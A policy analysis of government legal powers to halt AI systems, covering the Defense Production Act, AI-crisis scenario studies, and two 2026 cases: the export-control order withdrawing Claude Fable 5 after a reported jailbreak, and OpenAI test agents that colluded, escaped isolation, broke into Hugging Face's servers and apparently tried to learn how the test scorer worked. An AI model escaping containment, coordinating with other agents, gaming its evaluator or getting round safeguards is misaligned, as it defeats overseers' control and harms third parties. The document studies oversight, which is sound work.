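On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The company was refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, assumes that Hegseth meant Title I of the Act and argues that whether the Act would authorize this depends on exactly what the government demanded.

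Some agencies believe the statute lets them make a company accept an order for a product it does not normally supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, finds no clear statement of that power in the text. A regulation lets companies reject such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's position is therefore much stronger when it orders something the company already sells.

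If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, the government would argue that it was seeking the same product on different terms. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government.

If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude and remove its safety restrictions, it would more clearly be asking for a new product. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a New York magistrate judge refused. The government's case would be stronger now, because the FBI relied on a procedural statute, while the Defense Production Act expressly grants powers of compulsion. But forced retraining would raise the unsettled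 First Amendment question of whether training a model is expression.

Unlike a shutdown order, both demands are for more use of Claude. The power to put government orders first is the best-established part of Title I, but it is useless for a shutdown because the government would not be ordering any goods or services. It might help with the rest of the response in the test scenario. Official guidance lists cyberattacks among the events that Title I can address, so the government could probably claim priority for cloud capacity or a security firm's services. The ambiguity about new products would apply if the government told the developer to write a new shutdown mechanism, or to retrain the model so that its agents stayed inside their tests.

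Wilfully disobeying a Title I order carries a fine of at most $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is small for a company of this size, so only the prison term would worry the developer. Rozenshtein expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. If the order were to shut down a model, this would suit the government, because the model would be off during the days that mattered most. Rozenshtein also observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

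### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for short periods. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, would move the date to 11 December.

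The final bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has a division with the same title. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October the administration announced that it would use the Defense Production Act to spend $150 million on raising fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Congress therefore almost certainly extended the Act beyond September, but only for about ten weeks.

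In late October Congress had still not decided what to do about the laws expiring on 11 December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described a choice among a large year-end package, another short extension and a mixture of the two. A missed deadline is a real possibility, since the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War, and Mehra notes that President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of the missing provisions. If an AI emergency occurred during a lapse, the government would lack most of these powers, however broadly a court might have read them.

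The main bill for a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the law to September 2031 and narrow Title I by allowing its priority and allocation powers to be used only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. Supporters have also tried to attach it to larger legislation, including in the House through Davidson (2026), *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The new condition would mean little for AI, because a president can declare a national emergency at will.

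### The view that the powers are already too wide

Mehra argues that presidents have already stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text, which is about supplying the country with essential goods. She objects to President Trump's use of it to keep meat-processing plants open in the pandemic and to President Biden's use of it during a baby formula shortage. She also thinks Biden exceeded the statute when he used it to demand reports from AI developers, partly because he was responding to speculative future threats. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the law has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

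In the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum, Bullock and colleagues read the statute more broadly and call the public arguments against Biden's order "legally dubious". They argue that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as any other step, so a law about production can cover it. But they concede that demanding reports indefinitely in peacetime was unusual and raised a concern about executive overreach.

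This disagreement is mostly about what the government may fund, buy or learn, and the legal case for a shutdown power is weaker than the case for any of those. A president can plainly spend public money to raise fuel production, but it is much less clear that he can make one company switch off one model. Mehra and Grabow's good evidence that presidents overuse their existing powers therefore doesn't show that those powers would be enough in the test scenario.

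The history of the Defense Production Act bears on how Congress should write a new law. In 1950 the Act defined "national defense" as military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 11 attacks. If a shutdown statute had a trigger as vague as "national security", its scope could also expand, even without an amendment.

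Someone who thinks the existing powers are sufficient could argue that a developer will usually obey a government that threatens it, whatever the statute allows. That is plausible for a company with federal contracts and a reputation to protect. In the test scenario, though, the developer would stand to lose a great deal of revenue by obeying, and its lawyers could tell it that none of the five laws clearly applied.

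## What scenario studies say governments would need in an AI crisis

Studies that start from an imagined AI crisis mostly find that governments would be short of information, plans and technical staff. Few examine whether officials would have the legal power to stop a system. When these studies find a gap in the law, it usually concerns what developers must tell the government and how early developers must act on signs of danger.

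### Three invented crises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the early statement of this approach and is about the American federal government. It adapts scenario analysis, a method planners use for events of unknown likelihood. For each of three threats, it presents a plausible scenario, then examines how the government could detect, prevent or respond to the threat, and where the government would fall short.

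In one scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its AI research, which speeds up about tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful rival. Within a few days to a few months, the model has far surpassed the company's scientists, and nobody can control it. In another scenario, a foreign state steals a model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the last, a company publishes a model's weights after tests suggest that its safeguards work. Within months, somebody finds a cheap way around them, and people start using the model to help make biological weapons.

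In the loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development of the model, secure its weights and call experts together within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. They do not say which law would permit the halt, but they conclude that the government may need to have such authority in place before an emergency. This case is legally harder than the test scenario because the government would have to step in while the model is still inside the company.

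An emergency order would do little about the stolen or published weights, since nobody can recall them. For those cases, Wasil and colleagues recommend prevention, such as security requirements for developers and perhaps a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. These are ordinary regulations. So a shutdown power would help with only one of the paper's three main crises, and only if officials used it early.

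Most of the paper's ten recommendations are practical, such as regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people who understand AI, an AI emergency office, and drills. The proposal to station government inspectors inside AI companies would probably need a statute, unless the companies agreed to it.

### Knowing that an emergency has begun

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report the results of safety tests, but Wasil and colleagues noticed that a company had no duty to tell anyone about a dangerous ability its researchers found in some other way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Even if a warning reached the government, officials might not act on it. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat.

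RAND, an American research organisation, found similar problems a year later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers only loss of control, and examines how governments and developers would detect, escalate and contain it. RAND found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently when tested. There is also no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

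These gaps are mostly practical, and none of the report's main recommendations is a power to shut down a system. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, both of which would normally require legislation. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Even a well-drafted shutdown power would not solve that problem.

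China's national emergency plan already lists AI incidents, but researchers there still find a gap. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, reviews laws, standards and company commitments instead of inventing a crisis. It is concerned with AI systems that help someone build weapons of mass destruction or that escape control and copy themselves. Chinese emergency law has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The paper concentrates on the first two, a focus it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

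China requires pre-release assessments and incident reports, but Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers adopt frontier safety policies, which commit developers in advance to particular precautions if a model's dangerous abilities pass a set threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

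This legal gap is in ordinary regulation. China's experience suggests that a country that adds AI to its emergency law still needs duties that apply before an emergency. Officials could also use thresholds of this kind to decide when to start worrying, although the developer would usually do the measuring.

### What American agencies could already do

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are less worried about missing emergency powers. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, they assessed the federal government's readiness and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. They did not write a detailed scenario, but they had in mind incidents such as autonomous cyberattacks on essential services.

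Besides the National Emergencies Act and the two economic statutes that presidents use most, the scenario studies describe some faster tools. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives that federal agencies must obey within hours or days. In 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after the maker disclosed a critical flaw. But the directives bind only civilian agencies and the companies that run systems for them. In the test scenario, CISA could perhaps make agencies stop using the developer's model, but it could not make the developer switch the model off.

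Agencies can also skip the usual public comment on a new rule if they have "good cause". That makes rulemaking faster, but an agency still needs a statute authorizing the rule.

The report's advice on incident response is mostly about coordination. It recommends updating CISA's playbooks with help from AI companies, bringing those companies into a centre for sharing threat information, and holding regular exercises. Its main legal proposal is a board with subpoena power to investigate AI incidents. Egan and colleagues base this proposal on the record of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not compel companies to share information. Companies became reluctant to do so when that board investigated Chinese intrusions into telecommunications networks.

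That is good evidence for compulsory powers over information, but the board investigated after the event, publishing its findings on a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud almost a year later. Officials deciding whether to stop a model would need the logs the same day.

Planning has also moved slowly. The AI Action Plan called for including AI in federal incident-response doctrine. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the government's standards agency, was still "sketching the problem space".

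### Exercises with officials

RAND has also run crisis exercises with officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. They first learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

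The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system was. They did not think the government could do both. In all four exercises they tried to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines.

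*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. A rival then published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the leverage they had held over a single company.

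Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing. They had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They were also reluctant to act against a company the state had backed, because that meant admitting a failure. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain information. That might work with a national champion, but a government has less leverage over a rich foreign developer.

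Neither set of exercises produced findings about legal authority, which is not among the seven key issues in the American report or the six that dominated the European discussions. In the American exercises, fictional staff presented participants with courses of action, and officials who receive options that way may well assume that lawyers have already approved them.

CISA ran two earlier exercises in 2024, and participants in the first included Microsoft and OpenAI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the exercises were meant in part to explore how to share information and examine how companies respond to an incident. They led to guidance on sharing information voluntarily, so little can be learned from them about a developer that refuses to cooperate.

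### Hours, days or weeks

The studies assume very different amounts of time, partly because they are timing different things.

| Source | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Government halts development and secures the weights | 48 hours from detecting the warning signs |
| Wasil and colleagues | Government carries out an effective response | Perhaps only days or weeks |
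| Smith and colleagues | Officials learn that AI agents caused the attack | About a week after their first meeting |
| Egan and colleagues | Federal agencies obey an emergency directive | Hours or days |
| Egan and colleagues | Congress negotiates and passes an emergency law | Just over a week, for Covid relief in 2020 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers report safety incidents to the authorities | 24 hours in California and two days in the EU for the most urgent; 72 hours in New York |

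If the government has only 48 hours, a statute cannot require a public consultation or a vote in the legislature before the first order. It can still require a vote afterwards, as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does. It could also require officials to consult other governments or agencies, if they may skip this when time is short.

The Covid relief law shows that Congress can pass a law in about a week, but it is a weak precedent for AI. By March 2020 the emergency was obvious, and much of the law gave money to people and businesses. A bill to shut down one company's main product, based on evidence that only the company holds, would meet much more resistance.

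Reporting deadlines could use up much of the time officials have to respond. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the 48 hours began when the developer noticed the problem, it could report on time and still leave officials no time to act within that period. California's 24-hour deadline covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it probably would not apply in the test scenario.

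Finding out whose system is responsible may take even longer. In RAND's American exercises, a power to give orders to developers would have been useless for the first week, because nobody knew that a developer's model was involved. Participants looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. An AI emergency statute could let officials act before they know who is responsible by allowing them to give orders to whoever runs the affected machines.

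Chatham House, drawing on past crises and interviews, recommends contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data and impose temporary restrictions, within limits set by the courts. Automatic activation would have shortened the European officials' debate about whether they were in a crisis, though someone would still have had to establish that the conditions had been met.

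### What an invented crisis cannot test

Scenario writers choose how severe the crisis is, and that choice can decide in advance whether emergency law applies. RAND's cyberattack leaves 26 people dead and disrupts water and power systems, which would meet the trigger of almost any emergency law. An exercise built on it could not show whether officials would hesitate in a case like the test scenario, which has no deaths or measured losses.

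Scenario writers also choose how fast events move. Wasil and colleagues assume, among other things, that AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems do the research, and that developers may be unable to control their systems' goals. They defend these assumptions as plausible and accept that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all the assumptions were false. Their 48-hour target is a reasonable figure to plan around, but it follows from their scenario rather than from how quickly past incidents unfolded.

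Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the central term, "loss of control". Two studies that use the term can therefore be about preparing for quite different events.

The American exercises were also likely to produce a long list of missing capabilities, because finding them was one of the exercises' purposes. Note-takers recorded the capabilities that participants asked for and others that the discussion implied. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Their requests are useful evidence of what well-informed people would want in a crisis, but the exercises did not test whether those capabilities would have helped.

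Hardly anyone has tried the recommended powers in a real AI emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once a system is outside human control. RAND's researchers may repeat their exercise to see whether the outcome changes when participants can attribute the attack quickly. The same method could test an AI emergency statute. One group would face the crisis under existing law and another under a draft bill, with a lawyer ruling on each order and someone playing a developer that refuses to obey.

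## Two cases from 2026: the order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face

In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models within about five hours of a written order, although Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face's staff stopped them without knowing whose agents they were. The withdrawal is evidence about what existing powers can do, and the attack is evidence about what officials would need to know before any power, existing or new, would help them.

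### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

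On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

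Accounts of the Friday differ. An official said that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", but didn't say what the threat was. The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. The deadline seems to have been a demand without a legal order, because the written directive arrived only at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) from that night. The directive took effect immediately, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

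In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

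Officials went from a first warning to a worldwide withdrawal in about a day, and most of that day was spent on argument rather than legal procedure. The order worked because the developer's own service was the chokepoint. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, but that objection would apply to published weights, not to this order.

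### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis, so Just Security had to infer the likely statute from press reports. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it was a licence letter like the one Nvidia received in 2022.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither fits well. The first covers military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to nearly all foreigners and identified no military-intelligence use. The second lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if it covers a language model, the government still has to show that letting somebody use the model is an export.

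For a foreigner inside the United States, the government must show that Anthropic "released" technology to a user who never receives the weights. Its best argument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in America as an export.

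Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. The rules define controlled technology to include information needed to develop certain items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But that would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

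No court settled the question. Legion, a litigation technology company that had built on Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. It would have had difficulty suing anyway, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that normally lets companies challenge agencies in court.

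The government's internal procedure was also limited. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that a letter imposing a licence requirement needs no such review, and that this one did not get it, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore take a model off the market on its own. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

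### Whether the danger justified the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", publicly gave the government's reason. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

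Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one vulnerability, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

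Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with Kessler's account, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so nobody outside the government can check its evaluation. The order came less than a day after Amazon's first call, which left little time to evaluate what Amazon had found.

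The danger looks small on the public evidence, but officials still had reason to want a pause. On Friday morning they had a report from a large company that knew the model well, worried calls from several other companies, and a developer that told them not to worry. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no real jailbreak, but believes that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason. A pause of two or three days, with a duty to test the claim during that time, would have been easy to defend. Lutnick's order had no expiry date and did not commit the government to testing the claim.

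The order was also a poor match for the danger. Americans can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can, but the order did not restrict them. They lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The order also covered people who wanted the models for defence. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might even shut out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

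Anthropic's most general objection was that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before. Anthropic has since proposed that companies score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

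### How access came back

Anthropic sent specialists to Washington, and the two sides talked daily. In a letter on 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign staff. He told Anthropic that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

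By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made promises that went beyond this jailbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models. Anthropic says it will give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with the government before release. After the export-control order,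 however, Anthropic was negotiating nominally voluntary commitments while its best products were off the market.

Perez sees something useful in this ending, because access was restored in steps and on the basis of evidence, while existing rules on stopping AI barely cover restarting it. That is fair, but nobody had published the conditions in advance. Anthropic had to learn in private talks what would satisfy the government, and other developers could not treat the outcome as a rule.

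### Users outside the United States

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order barred cyber defenders in partner countries along with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the UK had no say in the decision and no right of appeal.

Sources disagree on whether Britain asked for an exemption. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Downing Street spent a weekend lobbying for one, and Washington answered that there was "zero chance". The prime minister's spokesman told Politico that no one had made such a request, according to the Russian site vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*.

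A House of Commons committee cited the restrictions in a report on 7 July about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The MPs warned that British scientists could lose access to important systems "at a whim", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 to test before releasing it in September, although similar American bodies had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has explained why, and the June order may be unrelated.

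An American official can cut off British users from an AI model in an evening. A foreign government that wants emergency powers over AI therefore also has to plan for losing a model that its hospitals or cyber defenders rely on, possibly without ever learning why.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed. It began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, and made the model generally available in July.

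OpenAI complied under protest. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

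Perez traces the delay, which no order required, to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The executive order of 2 June could not have provided the authority to require the delay, because under its terms the provisions on frontier models cannot be read as a mandatory licensing requirement.

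OpenAI's cooperation may not have been fully voluntary. It may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it had just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market, and it knew that refusing could bring similar action. After the Anthropic order, one person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

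Anthropic refused a telephone demand on 12 June but obeyed a written order that evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request alone. If those reactions are typical, informal pressure works better once a government has shown that it can issue a formal order, even one with a doubtful legal basis. An AI emergency statute could strengthen informal pressure in the same way. Its safeguards would apply to orders, so they would not protect a company that gave in to an informal demand.

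### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez's summary, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test four days later.

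| Who | Power to stop the agents | What they knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Could remove them from its own servers, without anyone's permission | That an attack was under way, but not who was behind it |
| OpenAI | Could end the test and switch off every agent | Had records of the test, but had not linked them to the attack |
| Federal government | Could investigate a crime and seek court orders; no clear power to halt a company's internal test | Probably no more than the companies did |

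Hugging Face was the best-informed party and had all the power it needed over its own machines. An emergency order could only have required it to do what it was already doing. But Hugging Face could not end the test, and until OpenAI traced the attack, it could not know whether the same agents were active on anyone else's servers. OpenAI could have stopped everything immediately if it had realised that the agents were its own.

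American officials have ways to act against an attacker they have not identified. In 2021 the FBI used a court warrant to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private companies' email servers. But it had to know which servers to clean, and it acted weeks after the hacking had become public. The executive order of June 2026 directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which helps after an attack has happened.

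An order like the one to Anthropic would not have helped here, even if the Commerce Department had known on the first day that the agents were OpenAI's, because this was an American company running a test on its own models. When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, officials learned whom to give an order to, but they still had no statute that clearly let them stop OpenAI from running such tests.

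Even after the disclosure, officials had an inaccurate picture of the incident. OpenAI's first account described a single system that strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. Reports by OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, replaced that account on 26 August. The outside researchers found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An official deciding in late July whether OpenAI could safely resume testing would have been assessing the risk from one system rather than from hundreds of agents working together.

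This makes the test scenario seem easier for the government than the real attack, since in the scenario the developer comes forward at the start. In July the most useful power would probably have been the authority to make AI companies check their records against Hugging Face's, rather than the authority to order a shutdown. Only a few companies run agents capable of such an attack, so an official with that authority could perhaps have found the source in less than four days. Hugging Face was also better able to respond than most victims would be. A hospital or a water company might not have noticed the agents, let alone removed them, and would have needed outside help much sooner.

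### If a dedicated statute had been in force

Nobody can say how an AI emergency statute would have worked in June or July, because that depends on how it was drafted. If it had required deaths or financial losses, officials could not have used it against Fable 5, but they could still have sent the export-control letter. If it had set a wider trigger, required written reasons and made orders expire after a few days, Anthropic might have lost a weekend of sales instead of 19 days. But officials with a clear legal power might also have used it more freely, and ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 when a request would have been enough. A statute that excluded conduct during safety tests might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

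Neither case shows what happens when a developer defies an order. Anthropic obeyed the only order the government issued and kept selling its other models throughout. The developer in the test scenario has so much revenue at stake that it might refuse.

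## What recorded incidents and existing AI laws show about the power to stop a system

Neither the order to Anthropic nor the attack on Hugging Face is typical of the harm that AI systems have caused so far. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined about 1,400 reported incidents and found that in roughly 80% of those he kept, nothing stopped the system. He also read forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. These totals suggest that governments mostly lack legal authority, but the details of his findings support a new emergency power less strongly than the totals do.

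### How Perez coded the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Perez used the May 2026 version, which predates both of that summer's cases. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model worked independently and read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight attached reports.

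The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. Perez dropped the 187 incidents in which it was incidental, which left 1,213. The models then recorded what had stopped the system: an automatic cutoff, a company's decision, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing. Finally, they coded whether a stop had been feasible, separating cases where someone had the means to stop the system but didn't use them from cases where the means didn't exist. In the second group, they also recorded whether the technology was missing or only the legal authority to use existing technology.

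A stop counts only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the harm was already over, so the incident counts as having no stop.

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Such scores are lower when most cases get the same answer, as they did here. Even so, the models agreed least on feasibility, and the finding about law and technology depends on those answers. For example, if a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, a coder could reasonably say either that the means to stop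 it existed or that nobody had the authority to make the company act.

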